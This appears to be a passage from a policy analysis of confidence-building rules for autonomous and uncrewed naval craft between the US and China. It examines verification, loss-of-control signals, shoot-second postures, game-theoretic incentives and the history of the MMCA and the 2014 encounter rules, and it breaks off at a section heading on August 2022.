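Someone who photographs every inch of a boat still cannot learn what its software will do. A promise about the software itself, such as a limit on which targets it may select, is therefore very hard to verify. The solution in CNAS's 2021 report is to write rules about outward behavior, which a rival can watch from its own ships without seeing any code. The 2024 report from CNAS goes further and separates what an observer can check from what stays hidden. The main contrasts are these:

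| An observer can often check | An observer usually can't tell |
|---|---|
| Whether a boat carries a visible weapon | When its software or operator will fire |
| Its position, course and speed | Whether a person is steering it |
| Whether it shows the agreed lights and markings | Whether the lights and markings are truthful |
| Whether the position it broadcasts matches the radar | Which state controls it, or whether a contractor does |
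| How many craft are in view | How many are in the area |

An observer also cannot know how the owner would react to losing the craft. CNAS notes that the reaction depends on the owner's true intentions, which may change.

The most dangerous unknown is the craft's rules of engagement. A rival can learn them only by provoking the craft, and each provocation shows only how the craft reacted that time. Routine good behavior is weak evidence of how a craft will behave in an emergency. Suppose a navy records 300 passes by its rival's boats, and every boat keeps the agreed distance. If the passes are independent, the navy can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such passes would break the rule. If the boat had lost its data link in only six of those passes, the navy can't rule out, at the same confidence, a breach rate of up to 39 percent for boats without links. If nobody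 was shooting during the passes, the navy can't tell from the record how the boats behave under fire.

Rules that each navy can check from a distance with its own radar have a political advantage, because they need no inspectors. CNAS reports that China tends to see verification as a benefit to the stronger side and wants trust to come before inspections rather than result from them.

### Distance, radio contact and sensors

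A rule on safe distance and right of way prevents collisions and gives people time to act. Two boats heading straight at each other, each at 30 knots, get one nautical mile closer every minute. If they must stay half a mile apart, an operator who gets an alarm at one mile has 30 seconds before they reach the limit. INCSEA sets no fixed distance, but a programmer usually needs one. If each navy chooses its own figure in secret, one side's boat may treat a pass as a threat when the other side's programmers considered it normal.

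Compliance is easy to observe because both sides can record the encounter on radar. However, a rival can exploit a boat that follows the rules predictably. If the boat always gives way to ships crossing from its right, a captain can keep approaching from that side until the boat has left the area. The captain would be breaking the COLREGs by failing to hold course, but the breach would appear only in a pattern of turns, each of which might have an innocent explanation.

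Radio contact lets a captain ask what a boat is doing before assuming it is a threat. CNAS proposes that both sides provide working frequencies for their uncrewed craft "as feasible". A captain can test compliance by calling, but may not know whether a sailor, a recording or an AI model is answering, so the rule should require the reply to include this information. A navy that wants to keep a boat hidden could also claim that contact was not feasible.

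Anyone with a transmitter can also pretend to be the boat's operator. Ships already broadcast their identity and position through a tracking system called AIS, and these signals can be faked. In May 2026 IMO adopted an alternative that adds authentication, and it expects the rules for it to take effect in 2028. Two navies could authenticate their messages in a similar way, but each would need a way to check the other's messages without gaining access to its control links.

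A ban on blinding sensors would protect the equipment a boat needs to avoid a collision. Shining a laser into its cameras or jamming its navigation could cause the accident the distance rule is meant to prevent, and jamming its data link would cut off the person controlling it. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement contained a similar rule on interference with command networks. The boat's owner can usually tell that it has been blinded, but may struggle to prove who did it or whether it was deliberate.

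The ban could also be awkward to follow. A warship's crew has good reason to jam a drone that is photographing its radar, but the ban would let the drone continue. Because American forces do much of their surveillance near China, Beijing might see the ban as protection for American spying. A craft's owner could falsely claim interference to excuse a reckless maneuver.

### Signals about who is in control

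If autonomous craft carried an agreed mark, a captain who saw it would know that a person may not have chosen the craft's maneuvers. The mark could be a painted symbol, a light, a flag or a radio broadcast. CNAS's 2021 report compares it with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot's signal is hard to fake because it shows the actual missiles. With a light that means "autonomous", an observer can check that the light is on but not that software is controlling the craft.

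A navy could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous, order it to harass a rival and blame the harassment on a software bug. It could also leave the mark off an autonomous boat so that the rival believed an alert officer was watching. Even an honest mark may be hard to interpret. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automation to a fully autonomous ship, and one boat may move between degrees during a voyage, so its light would have to change each time.

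CNAS also suggests giving whole types of craft a known behavior, much as some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others can't. For example, a navy could announce that its small gray boats always have a human operator. A rival could learn from experience whether those boats behaved as promised in ordinary encounters, but would still have to trust that a human was in control.

Shugart wants a signal to report that a craft has "gone rogue", so that the other side does not think the craft's government ordered its movements. Under the COLREGs, a ship that cannot maneuver properly already shows two red lights, one above the other, and most other ships must keep out of its way. A boat that its operator can no longer control may still steer well, so it needs a different signal.

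The boat could show this signal automatically after, say, 20 seconds without a valid message from its operator. If the fault were in the boat's software, the light might never come on, and the owner would have to give the warning by radio or hotline. The owner should also announce in advance what the boat will do in this condition, similar to the shipping code's fallback state. If the owner of boat A had announced that boat A would stop instead of racing home, boat B's owner could have programmed B to expect that.

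A rival can see the signal but cannot tell whether the loss of control is real, so a government could use a false signal to excuse an intrusion. Negotiators could deter this by letting the other side disable any craft that shows the signal and comes too close, since the owner might then lose the boat. But this would also give navies a reason to jam a boat's link, wait for the signal and then claim the right to disable the boat. Negotiators would have to decide which abuse they feared more.

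### Closed areas and nuclear weapons

Keeping autonomous craft out of certain areas would prevent encounters there. CNAS's 2021 report suggests excluding them from demilitarized zones, airliner routes, waters that several countries claim, and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast. Shugart prefers a milder rule that would admit uncrewed craft only if they were unarmed. Because he doubts that the two sides would agree on permanent areas, he would let either side announce one when tensions rose.

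Radar and cameras can reveal a large boat in a closed area, but small or submerged craft may escape detection. Checking whether a boat is unarmed is harder, because a weapon may be inside the hull. Countries could also use the rule to strengthen territorial claims. If China declared a zone around a disputed reef and American boats stayed out, Beijing could cite their absence as acceptance of its claim. A ban covering exclusive economic zones would favor China even more, because it would restrict American boats near China far more than Chinese boats near the United States. An agreement would at least have to state that staying out of an area does not mean accepting anyone's claim to it.

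A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft would keep a software fault or a hijacking from putting such a weapon out of human control. It would also reassure a government that a stray drone was not the start of a nuclear attack. A nuclear cruise missile is also an uncrewed aircraft, so CNAS's 2021 report limits the ban to craft that can return and be used again, such as bombers and submarines. The ban would then not cover Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed for a one-way trip.

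The United States would probably give up little by accepting a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he planned for the new B-21 to have a crew, partly because of its nuclear mission. But the ban would be among the hardest rules to verify. CNAS recommends it even though it lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things an observer can't readily check. The Pentagon also has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether a specific ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons, and one expert told CNAS that the ban might conflict with that policy. A government could cheat to gain a hidden nuclear weapon, but a rival might capture the uncrewed craft carrying it.

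### Never firing first

CNAS's 2021 report describes a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous craft fire only after someone has fired on them. A country could adopt it alone by announcing that its boats will return fire but never fire first. If every country did the same and every boat worked correctly, their boats would never start shooting at each other. Under this rule, boat B would not have fired when boat A raced toward it.

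A rival cannot verify in advance a promise that an uncrewed boat will not fire first. It can see only that the boat has not fired so far, and after a fight the two governments may disagree about who shot first. Recordings from several ships would help settle the disagreement, particularly if they came from more than one country.

The rule works badly if a sensor mistakes something, such as a flare, for gunfire. Both sides would then believe they were shooting second. If each boat makes this mistake once in 10,000 encounters, a pair will start a fight by mistake about once in 5,000. The limits on return fire described earlier would keep some of these fights small.

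A rival can also act against an uncrewed boat without firing on it, for example by ramming it, spraying it with a water cannon, throwing a net over its propeller or towing it away. Negotiators could count some of these acts as attacks, but each one they add is another event the software has to recognize and could misjudge. If the boat is cheap, its owner may do better to accept the loss and complain afterward.

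### Consultation

Regular meetings could keep a mistake from happening again, though they would not stop the first shot. CNAS's 2021 report also recommends that militaries talk before they send autonomous craft into a contested area, so that a rival can ask how the craft will behave. An answer such as "it turns away at 500 meters" is useful because the rival can later check it at sea.

Both sides can easily see whether officers attend the meetings, but not whether they are candid. A delegation may ask questions mainly to find weaknesses in the other side's software. A government may also cancel the meetings to punish its rival for something unrelated, as nearly happened to INCSEA's reviews in 1980.

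### An encounter at a disputed reef

To see how the rules would work together, suppose country X sends an armed, autonomous patrol boat to a reef that country Y also claims, where Y's coast guard has a ship with 40 people on board. The 2014 memorandum covers only naval vessels and military aircraft, but X and Y have agreed to include coast guards. They have also accepted all the rules above, except that neither will close the waters around this reef.

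1. A week before the patrol, X tells Y what type of boat is coming, which radio frequency it uses and that it will stop if it loses its link. Y replies that X has no right to be there. X can give such a notice, and Y can accept it, only because the agreement states that notices do not affect either country's claim.
2. At 2:00 a.m., the ship's radar detects a small craft three miles away. Its broadcast identity matches the notice, and a light marks it as autonomous. The captain calls on the radio. A recorded message answers at once, and an officer in X comes on 40 seconds later. The captain now knows whose boat it is, but not whether the officer is steering it.
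3. Their paths cross with the ship on the boat's right, so the boat gives way. The captain turns toward it again, and then a third time. By 2:30 the boat has left the reef. Nobody has come close to a collision, but Y has driven off X's patrol.
4. The officer orders the boat back, and its link fails on the way. The ship may be jamming it, or a satellite may have developed a fault. After 20 seconds, the boat stops and shows the signal for loss of control.
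5. The captain sends six sailors in a fast inflatable to tow the boat away. The agreement forbids seizing it, but the captain argues that a drifting, armed boat is a danger to shipping. Software that attacked anything fast and close would now open fire. This boat does not, because nobody has fired on it.
6. One of the sailors shoots at the boat's antenna. The software correctly detects gunfire, and the shoot-second rule permits it to fire back at the inflatable.

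An uncrewed boat that returns fire may kill six people to protect itself, while complying with every rule on firing. The shoot-second posture suits two machines much better than a machine facing people. This is a serious weakness because uncrewed boats are likely to meet crewed ships often.

X and Y could add a rule that an uncrewed craft may not fire at people or crewed craft without an officer's approval. With its link down, the boat would hold its fire and Y would tow it away. X would lose the boat but could demand its return. X may dislike this rule because, if it were published, Y's sailors would learn from it that they can safely board any boat whose link they have jammed. Y could not confirm that the boat's software followed the rule, so the six sailors would still be taking a risk.

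When the two sides met afterward, their radar records would probably show who had turned toward whom. The cause of the lost link would be much harder to establish. Y could support its denial by handing over the records of its ship's transmitters, but those records would also help X's engineers design a boat that Y could not jam.

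## The argument from self-interest, premise by premise

In the reef example, X and Y kept to most of their agreement although each thought the other had no right to be there. No court would have punished either of them for breaking it, and neither could inspect the other's software. People who expect real rivals to behave in the same way usually argue from self-interest:

1. Each rival would lose from a war that it did not choose.
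2. Uncrewed systems make such a war more likely.
3. Rules for encounters make it less likely.
4. Following the rules costs little military advantage.
5. Each rival will therefore adopt the rules and keep them, even without trust or friendship.

A rule that works like this is self-enforcing, meaning each side gains by following it even if nobody is punished for breaking it. Most drivers would keep to the agreed side of the road even without police, because a head-on crash would hurt them too.

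### Who makes the argument

In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre based their proposals on the "shared interests that all countries have in preventing inadvertent war". *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* makes the same argument about ordinary ships, that it is "in no one's interest" to let an innocent mistake at sea trigger a political crisis.

Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, makes much of the case from the Chinese side. In *China and US may be rivals, but cooperation is possible and desirable* (Zhou, 2020), he wrote that neither country wants a war but accidents can happen, and that the two militaries should discuss AI, among other subjects. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (Zhou, 2021), he suggested that the two countries lead in setting norms for military AI. Chan reports in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US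 tensions from escalating?* that Zhou later called for a mechanism like the one Washington and Moscow had agreed on. A former Pentagon official replied that relations were too tense for the comparison to hold.

Fu and Allen (2020) also urged common norms in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Fu Ying is a former Chinese diplomat, and John Allen is the retired general who had written about hyperwar.

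Zhou supports only part of the argument. These articles propose no rules for uncrewed craft and do not claim that China would give up little by accepting rules. Zhou even reports that when Americans ask for a safe distance, the usual Chinese reply is "You are safest when you stay away."

### An example with numbers

Suppose a serious clash would mean a loss of 100 units for each of two rivals, counting ships, lives and the chance of a wider war. The yearly probability of a clash is 5 percent if neither follows the rules, 3 percent if one does and 1 percent if both do. Without rules, each side's expected loss is 5 units a year (5 percent of 100). Following the rules also brings a loss, since a boat that keeps its distance sees less. The table adds this loss to the expected loss from a clash. All the numbers are invented, and lower totals are better.

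| Cost of following | Both follow | Only this side follows | Only the rival follows | Neither follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If following the rules counts as a loss of 1, a side does better by following them whether or not its rival does. Following them reduces the side's total loss from 5 to 4 if the rival ignores them, and from 3 to 2 if the rival follows them. Neither side needs to trust or inspect the other, so the rules are self-enforcing.

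If the burden of following the rules is 3, both sides prefer having the rules, because each side's total is 4 when both comply and 5 when neither does. But each is tempted to cheat, since a side whose rival complies can cut its own total from 4 to 3 by ignoring the rules. If both cheat, each side's total is 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the burden is 5, neither side wants an agreement, because each side's total would be 6 if both complied.

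Each side's compliance lowers the probability of a clash by two percentage points, which reduces each side's expected losses by 2 units. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore follow a rule if the burden of complying is less than 2 units. If both sides comply, each avoids 4 units of expected losses, so any rule with a burden below 4 would leave both better off. Rules with a burden between 2 and 4 would benefit both sides, but they need some kind of enforcement because neither government would follow them out of self-interest alone.

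Fuel, radios and software changes are probably a small part of what a side gives up by following the rules. It gives up far more if the rules stop it from harassing its rival or keeping the rival guessing. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit from reduced flexibility, and harassment brings it 4 units a year by discouraging the rival's patrols. It would then lose 5 units in total by following the rules, so it wants no agreement even though a clash would hurt it just as much as before.

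### Profiting from danger

A government that wants to avoid a war can still gain from the risk of one. The economist Thomas Schelling described brinkmanship as a contest in which each side lets the danger grow and hopes the other will back down first. Suppose aggressive flying by China raises the yearly probability of a clash by one percentage point, and this added risk is a loss of 1 unit for each side. If the flying also leads the United States to cut surveillance flights by an amount worth 3 units to China, China has a net gain of 2 units. The premise that both sides would lose from a clash is still true, but it no longer gives China a reason to make encounters safer.

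Shugart says Chinese officials try to discourage American operations near China "by deliberately raising the perception of risk". In remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, described risky Chinese intercepts as part of an effort to interfere with American forces. In *Weishe on the Water*, Carraway (2026) calls the Chinese navy a principal instrument of *weishe*, a Chinese concept that he contrasts with the Western distinction between deterring and compelling an opponent.

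All three are Americans describing a rival's motives, so Chinese accounts matter more here. The International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, interviewed experts in both countries for *Risky Competition* (2022). The report found that Beijing wants to avoid a crisis but is reluctant to make it easy for American forces to stay near China. One Chinese expert worried that clear safety commitments would make American crews less restrained, and an analyst summarized the Chinese position as "Don't come, and then it will be safe". Chinese experts also pointed out that the rules mainly protect American operations near China, since the PLA rarely operates near the United States.

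Chinese officials have reportedly made the same point by comparing safety rules to seat belts for speeding drivers. In 2026, War on the Rocks published an article about US–China crisis communication titled *Seatbelts for Speeders*. An editorial in the Chinese newspaper Global Times likens American forces to drivers who cut in front of others to show off.

The seat-belt objection applies even if the rules work. The two militaries encounter each other more than ten times a day, according to an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Suppose there are 4,000 encounters a year, each with a 1 in 80,000 chance of a serious clash. The yearly risk is then about 5 percent. Rules that cut the chance per encounter to 1 in 400,000 would lower the yearly risk to 1 percent. If the United States then felt safe enough to triple its patrols, the risk would rise to 3 percent. Both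 countries would still be safer than before, but China would face three times as many of the patrols it objects to. Cheap uncrewed craft would make such an increase easier.

A state that uses risk as leverage wants its rival to overestimate the danger while the real danger stays low. A skilled pilot can manage this by flying close enough to frighten another crew without hitting their plane. This is harder with autonomous craft, because software that the rival can't predict may also surprise its owner. According to a War on the Rocks essay on Schelling and AI, faster decisions and less human involvement make a crisis depend more on chance. A government that values control therefore has a selfish reason to accept rules that address real malfunctions, such as one requiring a signal for loss of control, even while it rejects rules that would stop it from frightening its rival.

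Governments may also see an opportunity in the crisis that follows a clash. Crisis Group quotes a Chinese military text that describes crises as a chance for the parties to "find out their opponents' cards" and finally reach a compromise, and adds that American officials sometimes see crises as opportunities too. Suppose one clash in a hundred leads to a war in which a government loses 10,000 units, while each of the other 99 brings it a diplomatic gain worth 20. The average loss per clash is then about 80 units, compared with 100 without the gains. The risk of war still outweighs the gains, but a government that is confident of avoiding war may count only the gains.

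### Cheap losses weaken the incentive

Uncrewed craft may make clashes more frequent, for the reasons given in earlier sections, but they can also make each clash less damaging. Suppose each side loses only 20 units in a clash between two uncrewed boats. With the same probabilities, each side's expected loss is 1 unit a year without rules and 0.2 with full compliance. Even a rule that imposes a burden of 1 unit would then leave both sides worse off, because each would lose 1.2 units in total. If clashes between uncrewed boats were also five times as frequent, the expected losses would match those in the original example, and the case for rules would be as strong as it was there.

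Uncrewed systems therefore strengthen the argument only if the increase in the number of clashes outweighs the reduction in damage per clash. Governments have a strong incentive to agree on rules when an uncrewed boat might fire on a crewed ship, because the possible damage is high. When only cheap machines are involved, governments may prefer to remain free to shoot down a drone as a warning.

Autonomy also makes provocation more rewarding. CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for information that a state gains by provoking an uncrewed craft and recording its reaction. When the craft is remotely piloted, the reaction shows how its operators are trained. When software controls it, the reaction shows something about the program, which may be running on every other boat of that type. A rule against close approaches would remove this source of information. If a navy could learn from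 one provocation how a hundred enemy boats would behave in a war, it might value that more than a small reduction in risk.

### How much the rules would help

Raul Pedrozo, a naval lawyer who opposes a US–China agreement, still credits INCSEA with a large effect. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), he reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, citing an article by a retired American admiral. These figures suggest how large the decline was, which Lehman and Winkler described only in general terms, though fewer encounters may explain part of the decline.

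A 60 percent reduction would be smaller than the one in the example. If full compliance cut the probability of a clash from 5 to 2 percent, with each side contributing half of the reduction, a government would save 1.5 units by following the rules. A rule that cost 1 unit would still be self-enforcing, but one that cost 3 would leave both sides where they started, at 5 units each.

The benefit shrinks further if the most troublesome craft are outside the agreement. Pedrozo writes that between 2005 and 2009 most Chinese harassment of American ships came from civilian agencies. In March 2009, two cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the US surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship. Chinese government vessels directed the cargo ships, but the navy vessel on the scene did not take part in the harassment directly. An agreement between the two navies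 would not have covered the cargo ships.

Hu (2021) recounts in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?* that Washington has repeatedly asked to extend the encounter rules to China's coast guard and maritime militia. If craft outside the agreement caused half the risk, each side would benefit by only 1 unit from its own compliance, and a rule that imposed a burden of 1 unit would no longer be clearly worth following. A government could also move uncrewed boats from its navy to a civilian agency more easily than a destroyer and its crew.

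### Would an agreement harm the United States?

Pedrozo advised the Pentagon during negotiations for the 1998 US–China maritime agreement. In a 2012 article, he calls a US–China INCSEA "a recipe for disaster" and gives six reasons, which bear on the claim that rules have little downside.

He feared that an agreement would make the Chinese navy look equal to the American one, which might help it win a larger share of China's defense budget. At the time, by his count, the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none. That comparison is out of date, since by 2020, according to Zhou, China's navy had more ships and submarines than the American one. It had grown that large without the prestige of an INCSEA.

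Pedrozo's most serious objection concerns the law of the sea. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their warships to move freely, while China objected to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone. He expected Beijing to use the negotiations to demand that American forces stay a certain distance from Chinese territory, then to seek fewer surveillance flights and eventually none. Crisis Group reported in 2022 that the legal disagreement appeared to have narrowed as China's forces operated more in other countries' zones, a change Pedrozo had thought possible. But Chinese experts still objected to the American presence on political and security grounds.

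Negotiators could avoid the concession he feared by limiting distance rules to the space between craft, without mentioning the coast. The Soviets asked for this in the 1970s. But uncrewed boats complicate this solution because they are cheap enough to use as a fence. If every craft had a right to 500 meters of clear water, a hundred boats placed slightly less than a kilometer apart would form a barrier almost 100 kilometers long, which no ship could cross without breaking the rule. An agreement would have to forbid using the distance rule to block a passage.

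Pedrozo also thought that existing rules were sufficient. He quoted Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, who was asked in 2011 about an INCSEA with China and answered, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." This argument is weaker for uncrewed craft than for destroyers, because several of the existing rules leave out uncrewed craft. But adding documents can also create problems. CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* argues that the 2015 air rules add a layer of ambiguity to stronger sources of law.

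Pedrozo also objected that an agreement from the Cold War would define the two countries as enemies. That concern seems less important when a retired Chinese officer recommends learning from the Cold War. Pedrozo's last objection was that China breaks its promises. He cites Chinese research in Japan's exclusive economic zone without the notice required by a 2001 agreement, and warning shots at Filipino fishing boats in 2011 despite a regional declaration on restraint.

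China's broken promises would be a decisive objection to an agreement that relied on its good faith, but the argument from self-interest is meant to work without good faith. The broken promises still matter because they suggest that China saw more advantage in breaking some commitments than in keeping them. The same is likely to be true of a rule that limits what China can do in waters it claims, but probably not of a rule about the lights on an uncrewed boat.

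### Safety that militaries want anyway

Some safety measures may require no military sacrifice because they also make weapons more effective. A boat that can distinguish a fishing vessel from a warship wastes less ammunition, and one that resists false signals is harder for an enemy to hijack. CNAS observes that militaries have strong reasons to want reliable, secure AI systems, since they need weapons that work in battle. They would hardly need an agreement to persuade them to adopt such measures.

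The same report warns that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind a rival. Each may cut testing short because it expects the other to do the same, and the pressure is usually greatest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Testing helps only if the weapon is ready in time, so a commander who expects to fight next month may reasonably accept a less reliable boat.

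Reliable target recognition also does not ensure considerate behavior. A boat can recognize warships very well and still have orders to cut across their bows. Keeping a safe distance, answering the radio and leaving a rival's sensors alone do little to make a boat a better weapon. These are the rules whose burden matters most, and the general military interest in reliability does not reduce that burden.

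### Whether rivals keep costly rules

Repeated meetings can help rivals keep a rule that isn't self-enforcing. Take the rule that costs 3 units, and suppose that each side will abandon it for good if the other breaks it. A government that breaks the rule saves 1 unit in the first year (3 instead of 4) but loses 1 unit in every later year (5 instead of 4). A government will therefore keep the rule if it gives each year at least half as much weight as the year before.

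If a government gives each year 90 percent as much weight as the year before, an 11 percent chance each year that its rival will catch it cheating is enough to deter it. This deterrent is weaker in a crisis, because a government that expects a war within weeks has little reason to care about next year's patrols.

A rival may also mistake a software fault for cheating. If each side has a 5 percent chance a year of a malfunction that looks deliberate, and both sides abandon the rule at the first apparent breach, the rule will last about ten years on average even if nobody cheats. Consultation after an incident can make the rule last longer if each side is willing to accept an honest explanation.

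Submarines show how a new type of vessel can make keeping an old rule too great a disadvantage. Under prize law, a warship generally had to bring the people on a captured merchant ship to safety before sinking it. A large cruiser could take prisoners aboard. A submarine had no room for them and few sailors to spare, and a single hidden gun could sink it while it waited on the surface. Germany restricted its submarine attacks in 1916 to keep the United States out of the First World War, but dropped the restrictions in early 1917 because it thought it could defeat Britain first. In 1936 it accepted a protocol that restated the old rule, then abandoned the rule again in the Second World War. The United States, which had condemned such attacks in 1917, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

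Both governments had accepted the rule when following it required little sacrifice. An uncrewed boat would have the same difficulty as a submarine, because it has no crew to search a ship and nowhere to put prisoners. But the submarine rule broke down during wars, whereas the rules proposed for uncrewed craft are meant mainly for peacetime. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect such rules to fail once a war starts, but not during ordinary patrols.

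The border between India and China is a closer comparison, since the two countries were at peace when their soldiers killed each other in 2020. Both had reasons to avoid a war, and their agreements were meant to prevent troop buildups and the use of firearms. The firearms rule seems to have held in the deadliest fight, when not shooting also protected each side from being shot at. The limits on troop buildups did not hold, perhaps because keeping them meant giving up a stronger position on disputed ground. This would fit the idea that rules are easier to keep when they don't require a state to give up an advantage, although one case isn't enough to confirm it.

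CNAS reports that cooperation there continued to break down after 2020. Both sides now regularly violate the agreements, and some Indians consider them almost meaningless. CNAS warns that breaking one rule in a set can weaken respect for the others. Negotiators may better protect the rules that require little sacrifice by putting them in a separate document from the more demanding ones.

### The tabletop exercise

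In 2023, CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution tested Shugart's draft rules in a simulated crisis. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts from leading laboratories. An attendee described the event in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, had helped pay for the project with a $100,000 grant.

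Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the exercise, which was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands. In the scenario, the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both powers deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. The organizers gave each group of participants a different set of rules that the two countries were assumed to have adopted before the crisis. Each group then considered how events might unfold.

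Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart argued that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. He said going first would also let the United States set the terms of the debate and put pressure on China. He added that if Chinese craft behaved dangerously, American ones would at least not add to the confusion, much as a careful driver is less likely to crash even among reckless ones.

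Giving different groups different rules is a sensible way to look for the effects of rules. But the groups were imagining a crisis, and CNAS was testing its own proposal. The result is informed advice, and it is better evidence of what people close to American policy would accept than of how Beijing would respond. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before, which suggests how little earlier work there was to check the conclusion against.

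### What going first would prove

The advice to act alone makes sense if the two countries lose different amounts by following the rules. Suppose the United States loses 1 unit and China loses 3. The United States then does better to follow the rules whether or not China does, while China does better not to. When the United States follows them alone, the yearly risk of a clash falls from 5 to 3 percent. Its total loss falls from 5 to 4, and China's falls from 5 to 3 without any effort. The United States would therefore be acting in its own interest, even though China would benefit more.

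The argument concludes that both rivals have an interest in a rule, but evidence that American forces would give up little by following it would not show that China has the same interest. China may gain more from harassment or ambiguity. Chinese participation in talks doesn't settle this either. China Daily (2026) reported that the two militaries discussed the encounter rules and maritime safety again in 2026, but attending a meeting is a much smaller concession than giving up close intercepts.

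Going first could also weaken Washington's bargaining position. If both countries followed the rules, the American total would fall further, from 4 to 2, while China's would rise from 3 to 4. Beijing would have little reason to believe a threat to drop the rules unless China joined, because dropping them would raise the American total from 4 to 5 as well as China's from 3 to 5. Washington would do better to offer China something worth between 1 and 2 units in return for joining, such as fewer patrols near a sensitive base. Both countries would then gain from full compliance.

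Shugart's plan lets the United States suspend the rules at any time, which suggests that he expects them to become more of a burden in a crisis. He argues that in peacetime American craft would probably behave this way anyway. This supports the claim that the rules would restrict the United States very little, but it also limits what a declaration could achieve. If the declaration hardly changes how American boats behave, it reduces risk mainly by letting Chinese commanders know what to expect, and this works only if they believe it. The plan therefore requires some trust, at least until Chinese crews have watched the boats long enough to judge for themselves.

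Shugart acknowledges that an American declaration might make China more suspicious. Because the United States would give up almost nothing by adopting the rules, Beijing could reasonably suspect that they suit American forces.

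## What the United States and China have done with such rules

The United States and China have held talks on safety at sea since 1998 and have had written rules for encounters since 2014. Their record is a test of the argument that self-interest alone sustains such arrangements. If it does, the talks and rules should survive the worst periods in the relationship, when a clash would be most likely to escalate.

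### From consultation to written rules

On 19 January 1998, the U.S. and Chinese defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that the Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. But much of the content came from the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), including yearly consultations whose details stay private. The MMCA left out the signals that American and Soviet ships used to communicate their intentions, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) provided such signals in 2014.

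On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), officers from the two countries could meet to discuss such flights, but the agreement contained no rule on how close a fighter could come, and the two governments disagreed about whether the American plane should have been there.

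A Chinese fighter intercepted another American patrol plane, a P-8, east of Hainan on 19 August 2014. According to the Pentagon, quoted by Peter Dutton of the US Naval War College in The National Interest's *MOUs*, the fighter crossed under the P-8 three times, flew with its wingtip within 20 feet of the American one, and then rolled over the top of the plane, 45 feet away. President Xi Jinping had suggested confidence-building measures to President Obama in 2013, and Dutton says the intercept gave Washington a reason to hurry. That November, the two ministries signed the memorandum on encounters and a second one on notifying each other of major military activities. They ran out of time to write rules for aircraft meeting in flight and added them ten months later.

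Dutton thought the memorandum required no change in how American crews operated, because it repeated rules they already followed. The memorandum also applies everywhere at sea, so a captain can obey it without conceding anything about whose waters they are. One Chinese academic gave Dutton a reason for Beijing to want the two memorandums that had little to do with preventing collisions. Beijing could use them to tie the United States to a stable military relationship before American politics turned against China.

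Neither the memorandum nor the MMCA provides any means of enforcement. Dutton asked whether China would discipline a pilot who broke the rules, and whether it would tell the Americans if it did.

### Unsafe encounters after 2014

Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef in the Spratly Islands. In December 2022, a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. In June 2023, a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the American destroyer Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait, and one night that October a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber. The US military reported all these distances.

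The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power records more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023, more than in the previous ten years. It also records about 100 similar cases involving allies and partners of the United States.

The count doesn't show what share of encounters were risky, but that share can be estimated. If the two militaries meet ten times a day, the figure in the Tsinghua essay cited earlier, they would have about 7,300 encounters in two years, and the 180 intercepts would be about one in forty. The rate for aircraft is probably higher, because the daily figure includes ships. Also, the Pentagon alone decided which intercepts were risky. Even so, most encounters seem to have passed without trouble, which would fit a Chinese policy of usually following the rules but sometimes frightening the Americans.

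Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said of Chinese crews, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive," according to the U.S. Naval Institute. American defense officials later reported fewer risky intercepts of US aircraft after Xi met President Biden in November 2023, although no new rule had come into force. The decline supports Paparo's view, since reckless individual pilots would not all have become careful after a summit. It also suggests that the leadership's wishes affected behavior more than the text of the memorandum did.

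### The suspension of August 2022

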